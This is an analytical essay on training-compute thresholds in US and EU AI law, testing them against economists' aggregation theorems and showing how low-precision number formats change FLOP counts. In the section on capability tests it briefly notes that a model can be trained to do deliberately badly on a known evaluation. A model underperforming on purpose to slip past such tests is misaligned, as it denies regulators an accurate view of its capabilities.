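# Training compute as a single regulatory threshold: the Hicks-Leontief aggregation conditions and where they fail

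## Training compute and the laws that draw a line with it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify the most powerful models, on which they place extra duties. A company has to be able to tell whether these duties will apply to a planned model before building it, when there is no model to test. The laws therefore set a number of operations, called a compute threshold, and the duties apply to models whose training exceeds it.

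*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to set a law's scope, and notes the common objection that most risks vary continuously while a threshold splits them into two categories. The compute threshold is also peculiar because it applies to a sum of rather unlike things. Economists have long studied when such a sum can stand in for its parts, and much of the dispute over these laws depends on the answer.

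### What the number counts

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large values. The laws set their thresholds on the total number of these operations, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with NVIDIA's A100, a chip for AI work. It performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so one A100 running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

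A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set in stages during training. In pretraining, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions carried out correctly. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or attempts tasks and the software rewards the good ones. In 2024, pretraining accounted for nearly all training compute, and Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at typically around 1% of the pretraining amount. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents pretraining compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation used to run models have both since grown in relative importance.

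For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. To learn from the error, it works backwards through the model and does two more calculations of the same size, which adds four operations. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, and the other finds how it depends on the intermediate values that the parameters acted on. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the work of relating distant parts of a long text. It holds for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models route each token through only some of their parameters, and for those the parameter count should include only the ones in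 use per token. Reinforcement learning does not fit the rule neatly, because the model also uses compute to generate the attempts it learns from.

The rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations for training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That is about 32,000 chip-weeks on A100s at full speed, or four weeks on 8,000 chips, though it would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute to 2.4 × 10^25. The first model is below every general threshold now in law, while the second is above the European threshold and well below the American ones. The larger model would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

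The total leaves out much about how a model was trained. The same 2.4 × 10^25 operations could come from a model half the size trained on twice the text. They could run on old chips or new ones, use 16-bit numbers or much less precise 4-bit numbers, and process carefully chosen text or unselected internet text. They could include extensive reinforcement learning or none. The sum gives every operation a weight of one, whether the training method is efficient or wasteful. That weight would be right only if these substitutions made little difference to what the finished model can do.

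### The lines, and where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. It required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected those models from theft, and share safety test results. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Three American states have since returned to the 10^26 threshold. California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use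 the same wording.

| Measure | Line (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Adopted June 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The state dates come from three law-firm notes: Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) for California, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* for Illinois.

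The executive order offered no derivation of 10^26. Its drafters meant the figure to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The choice seems to reflect some proposals at the time to set the threshold above every model already on the market. Pistillo and colleagues put 10^26 at roughly five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the 10^26 figure remained in use.

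As training compute grows, new models cross thresholds that were set above all existing ones. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado dates the first crossing of 10^26 to February 2025, with xAI's Grok 3. She cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it takes about twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

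### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds link compute to risk only indirectly. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with loss (the error a model makes in predicting text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, since a more capable model can do more damage if misused and more people will come to depend on it. They concede that each correlation is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

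Compute can be a crude proxy for risk even when every link in this chain is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three correlations is 0.9 and that the errors in each link are independent. In a simple linear model, compute and risk then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so compute accounts for only about half of the variation in risk. In practice, loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but capabilities sometimes jump. Pistillo and colleagues recall that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some dangerous models also need very little compute. When researchers set MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, to look for toxic ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours.

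Laws use training compute as a threshold mostly because it is practical for regulators. A count of operations is a single number that is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on which chips were used. Developers estimate it long before training starts because they have to reserve chips and money, so they can know their legal position in time to prepare. Large training runs are also expensive, which keeps universities and small firms out of scope without a separate exemption.

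The count is also verifiable, in the sense that outside checks look feasible. Cloud companies bill for chip-hours, and an inspector could use those to estimate the operations without seeing the model's design or data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes all rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming a total or finding an unreported run.

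California's legislature evidently found these administrative advantages persuasive. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, but under a test of capabilities, developers would struggle to tell early whether they are covered.

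Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot evade the threshold by using less compute, because the model would be less capable and so less risky. They say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". With those fixed, more operations do tend to produce a better model, so a threshold on operations works as a threshold on capability. When the architecture or algorithm changes, that relationship is no longer guaranteed. Heim and Koessler regard improvement in algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. That is a fair judgement of motive, but a regulator who wants to catch capable models has the same problem either way.

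They are also unconcerned that there is no standard method for counting training compute, arguing that with totals growing fourfold a year, the exact details are not critical. This is right for following the trend, since an error of a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. But the counting method can decide which side of a 10^25 threshold a company's planned run falls on, if the run comes to 9 × 10^24 under one method and 1.1 × 10^25 under another.

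### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. She concludes that thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Part of her evidence is the improvement in small models. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average of the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits better data, better optimization, and training on the outputs of larger models. But these comparisons are based on parameter count, which is only one factor in training compute. By the rule above, training an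 8-billion-parameter model takes as many operations as training a 176-billion-parameter one if the smaller model trains on 22 times as much text. Some of the improvement in small models may therefore reflect more compute per parameter. The figures show clearly that parameter count is a poor guide to performance, but they are weaker evidence that the number of training operations is too.

Her argument from prediction seems stronger. To justify a particular number, a legislature would need to know at what scale dangerous abilities appear. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to performance, predict pretraining loss, but their record on specific abilities is mixed. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have changed erratically. Many of the curves are also fitted to fewer than a hundred models. She points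 out that no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26.

The executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. By the time Hooker wrote, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it by a factor of six, but she saw no sign that such models posed a distinctly different risk from their predecessors. Developers could also avoid the threshold by keeping the biological share of their training data below half.

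She also objects to the unit. Two models with the same total get the same treatment even if only one of them has had safety training. Techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler also cite, but they add little or nothing to the total. She proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that moves, so that each year regulators look at the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several measures, which might include compute.

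Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is meant only to start an inquiry. The developer notifies the regulator and evaluates the model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would leave time to adjust the threshold. Two years later, *Beyond Training* (2026) still finds the thresholds useful for a first screening, but notes that no existing regime imposes a duty based on the compute used after training, when people use the model.

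The reply holds for models above the line. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing (and, under the EU Act, risk mitigation and cybersecurity work), but the evaluation can correct the mistake. The reply doesn't address dangerous models below the line, because nobody orders the evaluation that would reveal the danger. Hooker's worry about small, efficient models concerns these cases. A legislature can reduce the problem by adding a second way for models to be covered, as the EU Act does by allowing the European Commission to designate a model individually when its capabilities match those of models above the line.

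### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing three kinds of threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for instance, limit the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold specifies a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a model's developer must add safeguards. A compute threshold is based only on the amount of computation used in training.

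Regulators care about risk, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about building and releasing models, and use compute to identify which models to examine.

Regulators can also test models' capabilities directly instead of measuring compute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and asks their developers to submit them for voluntary review before release. This measures something much closer to the danger than compute. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that evaluators have no standard method, that a developer can train a model to deliberately do badly on a known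 test, and that failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that it is absent. Tests also need a model to run on, whereas a duty that must apply during training, such as protecting the unfinished model from theft, needs a trigger that the developer can calculate beforehand.

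## When many inputs can be replaced by one total

Developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but only because the count treats every operation as equal. Economists do something similar when they combine lathes and lorries into "capital". Two theorems give conditions under which such a total, called an aggregate, can replace its parts. The composite commodity theorem concerns prices, and the separability theorem concerns how the inputs work together. Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, describes these as the two most general justifications for aggregating goods.

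### The composite commodity theorem

The theorem goes back to Wassily Leontief in 1936 and John Hicks in 1939. In Hicks's version, quoted by Brown (1980) in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, a collection of goods can count as one commodity "so long as their relative prices can be assumed to remain unchanged".

Suppose a buyer chooses quantities x₁, x₂ and so on of the goods in a group, plus an amount z of everything else, to get the best result U(x, z) that a budget m allows. The goods in the group have base prices b₁, b₂ and so on. Their current prices are always θb₁, θb₂ and so on, with the same multiplier θ for every good. The price of z is q. Now value the group at its base prices:

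X = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The buyer spends θX on the group, as if X were a single good with price θ. U\*(X, z) is the best result the buyer can get from z together with any bundle worth at most X at base prices. According to the theorem, the X and z from the buyer's detailed choice also maximise U\*(X, z) subject to θX + qz ≤ m, which is a simpler problem with only two goods.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the best detailed choice has total X, but some other affordable pair, X′ and z′, gives a higher U\*. By the definition of U\*, some bundle x′ worth no more than X′ at base prices produces that higher result together with z′. This bundle costs at most θX′ at current prices, so the buyer could have afforded x′ and z′, which contradicts the assumption that the original choice was best. Conversely, the best pair in the simple problem, together with the best bundle for that pair, solves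 the detailed problem.

The definition of U\* relies on fixed relative prices. The best bundle for a given X depends on the base prices, so if one price changes relative to the others, buyers choose different bundles and the old U\* no longer describes what they get. The proof also assumes that buyers optimise. U\* is the best result that X can buy, and a careless buyer gets less, so two buyers with the same X can get different results.

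Suppose a workshop makes its product from timber and steel, and its output is the square root of the kilos of timber times the kilos of steel. Timber costs $1 a kilo and steel $4, so X is the kilos of timber plus four times the kilos of steel. The workshop produces the most by spending half its budget on each material, which makes U\* equal to X/4. With $80, it buys 40 kilos of timber and 10 of steel, and produces √400 = 20 units. If both prices double, $80 buys 20 kilos of timber and 5 of steel, so X falls to 40 and output to 10, which is still X/4. Someone who knew only X could therefore predict the output exactly.

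Now suppose steel falls to $1 a kilo while the price of timber stays the same, so the workshop switches to equal amounts of each. If it buys 16 kilos of each, X at the old weights is 16 + 4 × 16 = 80, as before, but output is 16 instead of 20. X still gives a kilo of steel four times the weight of a kilo of timber, although in the new mix an extra kilo of either adds the same amount to output. Bad purchasing can also reduce output without changing X. A manager who bought 64 kilos of timber and 4 of steel at the original prices would also have an X of 80 and an output of 16.

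Diewert points out that the theorem restricts only prices, not tastes or technology. He gives a version for profit-maximising firms that doesn't even need smooth production functions. Brown lists several reasons why prices might move together: a monopolist or a government may fix them, or competition may align them in the long run. He adds that a grouping can be valid over one time span and useless over another.

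### Prices that move almost together

Relative prices do move in practice, so economists have asked how much they can move before the theorem becomes unreliable. Diewert models each price as the group's general price level times a fixed factor times a random disturbance. If the disturbances average zero, have constant variance and are uncorrelated from one period to the next, then in a flexible model of the firm the error in the aggregate has a constant average, which can be absorbed into the constant term of a regression. Brown also thinks that small departures from proportional prices matter little.

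Lewbel (1996), in *Aggregation without Separability*, went further and allowed relative prices within a group to vary. Reed, Levedahl and Hallahan (2004), in *The Generalized Composite Commodity Theorem and Food Demand Estimation*, explain that these relative prices must be statistically independent of the groups' general price levels and of the buyer's income. Demand for a group at a given price level is then an average over the relative prices that might occur. Because the distribution of relative prices is the same at every price level, this average gives a stable relationship between the group's price level and demand for the group.

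For the workshop, steel would have to be relatively cheap just as often when materials in general are expensive as when they are cheap. X would then predict output on average, with some error each year. If steel always got relatively cheaper when materials in general got cheaper, the errors would depend on the price level and would no longer average out in the same way.

Reed and colleagues say that tests always reject the original theorem, because it requires relative prices to stay constant. Lewbel's weaker condition often fails too. In *Tests of the generalized composite commodity theorem*, Sato (2019) tested it on sales data for dairy products and rejected independence for most of them, even though dairy products are much more alike than the inputs to a training run.

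### The separability theorem

Leontief published the other theorem in 1947. It uses the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one input that replaces a unit of another while the result stays the same. Suppose a result f(x, z) depends on a group of inputs x and on other inputs z. The group can be replaced by a single number g(x), so that f(x, z) = F(g(x), z), exactly when the marginal rates of substitution inside the group do not depend on z.

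One direction takes a line of calculus. If f has the form F(g(x), z), the marginal rate of substitution between x₁ and x₂ is the ratio of their marginal contributions:

(∂F/∂g × ∂g/∂x₁) ÷ (∂F/∂g × ∂g/∂x₂) = (∂g/∂x₁) ÷ (∂g/∂x₂)

The terms that involve z cancel. To prove the converse, Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, fixes any value z₀ and defines g(x) as f(x, z₀). This works only if two bundles that tie at z₀ also tie at every other z. When f is smooth, this follows from the marginal rates of substitution, which are the slopes of the curves along which the result stays constant. If the slopes don't change with z, the curves don't either, so bundles that tie at z₀ tie at every z. The result then depends on x only through g(x).

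In Bergstrom's counterexample, a commuter's preferences cover cars, bicycles and petrol. She would rather have a car than a bicycle if she gets ten gallons of petrol a week, but would rather have the bicycle if she gets none. No single measure of "vehicles" is right in both cases, because her ranking of cars and bicycles depends on petrol, which is outside the group.

According to Brown, the economist Robert Solow thought the condition would seldom hold in the real world, even approximately. For example, the number of trucks that can replace a bulldozer probably depends on how many workers are available to drive them. Solow did see one promising class of cases, where production has two stages and the grouped inputs make a single intermediate product. Different kinds of generating equipment all produce electricity, and a factory's production doesn't depend on which generator supplied it, so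 generating capacity can legitimately be treated as one total.

Economists usually also want a price index for the group, so that the group's price times its quantity equals what the buyer spends on it. Brown explains that with more than two groups, this requires g to double whenever all its inputs double. *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) treats the use of such price indexes separately from whether a buyer can divide a budget among groups at all. A regulator who only wants to compare a quantity with a threshold does not need the price index.

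Using the plain sum x₁ + x₂ + … as g requires much more. All bundles with the same sum must give the same result, so each input must replace any other one for one, whatever the mix. The workshop is far from meeting this condition. It makes 20 units from 20 kilos each of timber and steel, from 40 of timber and 10 of steel, or from 80 of timber and 5 of steel, and the plain sums are 40, 50 and 85 kilos. If we added skilled labour that simply multiplies output, timber and steel would still be separable from labour, with g equal to the square root of their product, but no weighted sum of timber and steel could replace g.

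Sharir and Weiss (1978), in *A Composite Good Theorem for Simple Sum Aggregates*, studied plain sums from the price side. Minagawa and Upmann (2016), in *Price Effects on Compound Commodities*, show how such a sum, which counts units, differs from Hicks's composite, which measures spending. In their model, each good's price is a multiple of its own basic price plus a flat charge per unit that is the same for every good. The total number of units then behaves like a good whose price is the flat charge. If the charge rises and the buyer receives enough extra income to stay equally well off, the number of units cannot rise.

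A rise in the proportional part tends to have the opposite effect. It makes the expensive goods relatively more expensive, so the buyer replaces each unit of them with more than one unit of something cheaper. The count goes up although the buyer is no better off. (This holds if the charges cover all goods, or if goods outside the group are not on average substitutes for those inside it.)

Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, shows that even an approximate aggregate needs Leontief's conditions to hold approximately, unless the functions involved become increasingly irregular as the approximation improves. This largely rules out a sum that is roughly right when the inputs are far from separable.

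### The dispute over capital

The best-known dispute over aggregation was about capital. In the 1950s the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson questioned whether an economy's varied machines and buildings add up to a quantity that can go into a formula for output. The value of a machine depends on the rate of profit, which the formula was supposed to help explain. In 1960 Piero Sraffa published a case called reswitching. As the rate of profit rises, firms may switch from one technique to another and then back, so nobody can rank the two techniques by how much capital they use. Paul Samuelson worked out in 1962 the special assumptions under which a single quantity of capital gives the right answers, and by 1966 both sides accepted that reswitching was possible in general. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, still call the aggregation problems "insurmountable" and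 complain that applied economists ignore them.

Brown describes simulations in which Fisher and his colleagues built artificial economies that violated the aggregation conditions, then fitted aggregate formulas to them. The standard formula predicted wages well whenever labour's share of income was roughly constant. An aggregate may therefore fit well only because the mix of inputs hardly changed while the data were being collected, so a good fit doesn't prove that the aggregate is sound. The same caution applies to the correlation between training compute and capability.

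### The conditions in training terms

These economists were writing about households, investors and factories. No published work appears to apply the composite commodity theorem to training compute, so the application below extends their results beyond what they claimed.

We can treat each kind of operation as a good. Operations differ in precision (16-bit or 4-bit), in use (a larger model or more text), and in training stage (pretraining or reinforcement learning). The price of an operation is the chip time or money the developer gives up to perform it, and U is the capability of the finished model. The other inputs, z, include the quality of the data and the training algorithm.

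The composite commodity theorem weights each kind of operation by its base price, so its total measures spending. That total matches the legal count only if every kind of operation costs the same and continues to. If a low-precision operation costs half as much as a high-precision one, the theorem gives it half the weight, but the legal count weights both equally. A developer who switches to cheaper operations and performs more of them can raise the legal count without getting a better model, much like Minagawa and Upmann's buyer.

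The theorem also assumes that developers choose the best mix of inputs. Large runs are expensive, so developers have good reason not to waste operations, which supports using compute as a measure. But a company may want more than capability from a run. If it expects millions of users, it may accept less efficient training to get a model that is cheaper to operate.

A compute threshold can change relative prices. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations in Europe faces extra duties because the last tenth or so of them exceed the threshold. Improvements that add little to the count, such as the after-training techniques Hooker describes, don't trigger these duties. The threshold therefore makes counted operations more expensive relative to these alternatives, at the point where the regulator needs the ratio to stay fixed. The size of the effect depends on the duties. Developers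 probably won't redesign a run costing tens of millions of dollars to avoid paperwork, but they might to avoid a heavier burden.

Even if all these conditions held, U\*(X, z) would still depend on z. Under the theorem, one total can replace the different kinds of operation, but this doesn't justify ignoring the algorithm or the data. Ignoring them would require compute to be a sufficient statistic, meaning that once compute is known, other details of training don't improve predictions of capability or risk. This much stronger requirement would be met if all developers used similar algorithms and data, or if the quality of these inputs always rose in step with compute.

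Lewbel's condition suggests a more realistic standard. Efficiency here means the capability a developer gets from each operation, relative to what is typical. If efficiency varies between training runs but is independent of their size, compute predicts capability correctly on average, with the same scatter at every scale. There are two reasons to doubt this independence. The first is that the companies with the largest runs may also have the best researchers. That would widen the gap between the top models and the rest, which does little harm to a threshold meant to catch the top ones. The second, more harmful to the threshold, is that algorithms improve while the threshold stays fixed, so later models below it will be more capable than earlier ones that used the same compute.

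The separability theorem requires the trade-off between kinds of operation to be the same whatever the algorithm and the data. This is plausible for hardware, which resembles Solow's electricity example. If two chips do identical arithmetic, the resulting model doesn't depend on which one did it. The requirement is less plausible for the choice between a larger model and more text. A developer who has run out of fresh text can only repeat the old text, so extra operations used on text should become worth less relative to operations used on a larger model.

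A plain count also requires operations to substitute one for one, which is approximately true near a developer's best mix. A developer who optimises shifts operations between uses until the last operation in each use adds the same capability for its cost. If all operations cost the same, moving a few more of them then barely changes capability. Farther from the best mix, operations don't substitute one for one, as the workshop's three recipes showed. A plain count is therefore most reliable when developers all train in roughly the best way known at the time, and least reliable when they train in very different ways.

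Analysts sometimes try to repair the count by using effective compute, which multiplies operations by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. This works only if a better algorithm is equivalent to the same multiple of operations at every scale. If it triples the value of compute in small runs but multiplies it by ten in large ones, no single factor is right for both. Fisher found a similar condition for capital, which Brown summarises. If each firm has its own kind of capital, and output doubles when all inputs double, the different kinds can be added up only if each is equivalent to a fixed multiple of a standard kind. Brown thought this highly restrictive, since it would mean treating a classroom's sound equipment as equivalent to, say, three times its desks.

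### What a threshold needs

A threshold has to meet a weaker condition than a full aggregate because it only sorts models into two groups. It works perfectly if the models whose operation count reaches the threshold are exactly those dangerous enough that lawmakers want the duties to apply. It doesn't matter if the count ranks two models trained with about 10^22 operations in the wrong order, or two trained with about 10^27. In mathematical terms, only one level set of the count (the combinations of inputs that give the same total) has to match one level set of danger. Fisher's discouraging result about approximate aggregates concerns an entire function, so it doesn't settle whether a single threshold can work.

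Even one level set is hard to get right, because every way of using T operations, with any algorithm and any data, would have to be equally dangerous. In practice, the regulator only has to worry about combinations that developers actually use. Europe and the American states have chosen different thresholds, so if both are aiming at the same level of danger, at most one can match it exactly.

A threshold used only as a first filter can meet a looser requirement, which is that no dangerous model falls below T. If danger rises with capability, the best model anyone can train with T operations must be less capable than the level that worries lawmakers. That best result is U\*, the function in the composite commodity theorem. So a regulator who uses compute as a filter should base the threshold on the most efficient runs rather than typical ones. The regulator also has to keep checking the threshold,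 because U\*(T, z) rises whenever someone finds a better algorithm.

### How often a threshold would miss

A simple model illustrates how large the errors could be. Suppose efficiency varies log-normally among developers, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 3. This factor is assumed for illustration. About two-thirds of developers would then get between one-third and three times the typical capability per operation, measured as equivalent compute.

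A model trained with 1/k of the threshold compute matches a typical model at the threshold if its developer is at least k times as efficient as usual. If s is the factor for one standard deviation, the probability of this is

1 − Φ(ln k ÷ ln s)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a model at one third of the threshold, ln 3 ÷ ln 3 is 1, so the developer has to be one standard deviation above average, and the chance is about 16%. At one tenth, ln 10 ÷ ln 3 is about 2.1 and the chance is about 2%. The results depend heavily on the assumed spread.

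| Compute relative to the threshold | Spread of 2 | Spread of 3 | Spread of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| One tenth | 0.04% | 2% | 8% |
| One thirtieth | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 2% |

With a spread of 3, a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European threshold, has about a 2% chance of matching a typical model at the American threshold. That chance is small for any single model, but small runs far outnumber large ones. If a hundred developers each train a model at a tenth of the threshold, about two of those models should match the typical model at the threshold.

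The model also shows why the typical run is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. If training runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, half of the AI models exactly as capable as a typical one at the threshold would have used less compute than the threshold, because their developers were more efficient than average. Small runs are more common, so the true share would be more than half. Even with runs spread evenly, the regulator would have to set the threshold at a tenth of the typical compute to miss only about 2% of these models.

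The worst assumption here is probably that developers' efficiencies are independent of one another. When someone publishes a better training method, many developers adopt it, and their models all become more capable at about the same time. If typical efficiency triples while the threshold stays fixed, the chance that any model at a third of the threshold matches the old typical model at the threshold rises from 16% to 50%. Extreme efficiencies may also be more common than a log-normal curve implies, in which case the figures for one tenth and one thirtieth are too low.

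### Purchases and danger

Applying a theorem about consumer choice to dangerous technology may seem odd, because buyers choose goods to be better off, while developers presumably don't choose operations to make a model more dangerous.

The objection is partly right about the composite commodity theorem. The mathematics works for anything that somebody maximises, and Diewert's version is about a firm's profits. But the total summarises only what the developer is trying to achieve. If danger always rises with capability, a total that tracks capability also ranks models by danger. If danger also depends on the mix of inputs, such as how much of the training data is about pathogens, two runs can have the same total and the same overall capability while one is much more dangerous.

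The right weights depend on what the total is for. In *Properties of Demand Functions for Linear Consumption Aggregates*, Aasness (1990) gives the example of alcoholic drinks, which a health department would measure in pure alcohol, a transport planner in litres and a finance ministry in tax revenue. Each total would be wrong for the other two purposes. Biden's executive order similarly set a lower threshold for biological models, which in effect gave an operation in such a model a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one.

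The objection doesn't apply to the separability theorem, because its proof involves no buyers or prices. Bergstrom states the theorem for preferences over consumption, but the argument works for any consistent ranking, including a ranking of training runs by danger. The operations can be replaced by one number only if their trade-offs in producing danger don't depend on anything outside the group. That number can be a plain count only if the operations are interchangeable, which is hard to believe. For a model of a given size, training on a trillion tokens of chemistry papers takes as many operations as training on a trillion tokens of novels, but few people would expect the two to add equally to the risk of a chemical weapon.

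## One training run on different chips and number formats

Identical arithmetic gives the same model on any chip, which made hardware look like the most promising place to replace many inputs with one total. But chips now offer several number formats, which differ in how many bits they use per number, and developers mix these formats in one training run.

A format with fewer bits can represent fewer values. The 16-bit format BF16 was long the standard for training, and many developers now use the 8-bit format FP8. A 4-bit number (FP4) can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, explains how the company's 4-bit format, NVFP4, works with so few values. Each group of sixteen numbers shares a scale factor, and dividing by it turns the largest number into 6. If the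 largest is 0.03, the factor is 0.005. A value of 0.011 then becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.010, while 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. The calculation loses detail, but a chip can do far more 4-bit operations per second.

The compute thresholds still count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

### Three counts of the same run

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens in 8-bit, then on another 10 trillion in 16-bit. By the rule of thumb, this takes 10^26 8-bit operations and 6 × 10^25 16-bit operations. Some developers finish training in a higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens with NVFP4, then in 16-bit until the total reached 6 trillion.

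A plain count gives 1.6 × 10^26, so the model is above the American threshold of 10^26.

If each operation is weighted by its number of bits, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, and the total is 1.1 × 10^26. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) measures training compute this way, multiplying the usual operation count by the number of bits and dividing by 16.

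The third method weights operations by the chip time each takes. On a chip that does 8-bit work 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit work, the 8-bit part counts as 2.3 × 10^25 16-bit operations. The total is then 8.3 × 10^25, and the same model is below the threshold.

Both weighted totals are in 16-bit equivalents. In 8-bit equivalents they would be 2.2 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26, so a legislature that adopted weights would also have to specify its threshold's format. 16-bit seems the natural reading for a threshold chosen in 2023.

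### Relative prices across chip generations

The composite commodity theorem would justify price weights if the prices of the different operations always moved in proportion. Chip makers' specifications show whether they did. The table lists each number format's peak speed relative to 16-bit on four NVIDIA chips, from oldest to newest, and the hypothetical run's total at each chip's prices.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Total for the run |
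|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2× | not supported | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| GB200 | 2× | 4× | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| GB300 | 2× | 6× | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Rubin | 4.4× | 8.8× | 8.3 × 10^25 |

The H100 ratio comes from *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre. The two middle rows are from *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. The Rubin ratios follow from the specifications on NVIDIA's product page.

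An 8-bit operation took half as much chip time as a 16-bit one on three successive chips, then less than a quarter as much on Rubin. The relative chip time of 4-bit operations changed with every chip that supported them. Between the H100 and Rubin, the chip time for a 16-bit operation fell by a factor of about four, and for an 8-bit operation by almost nine. These changes in relative chip time violate the price condition. Weights based on the H100 would overstate the chip time of 8-bit work on Rubin, relative to 16-bit work, by a factor of more than two.

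The number of bits doesn't determine the price either. According to the specifications in Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, a Rubin chip performs 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second but only 0.25 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations. One costs seventy times as much chip time as the other, and the state laws, which cover "integer or floating-point operations", count them equally. (The price difference means that few developers would train with integers on this chip.)

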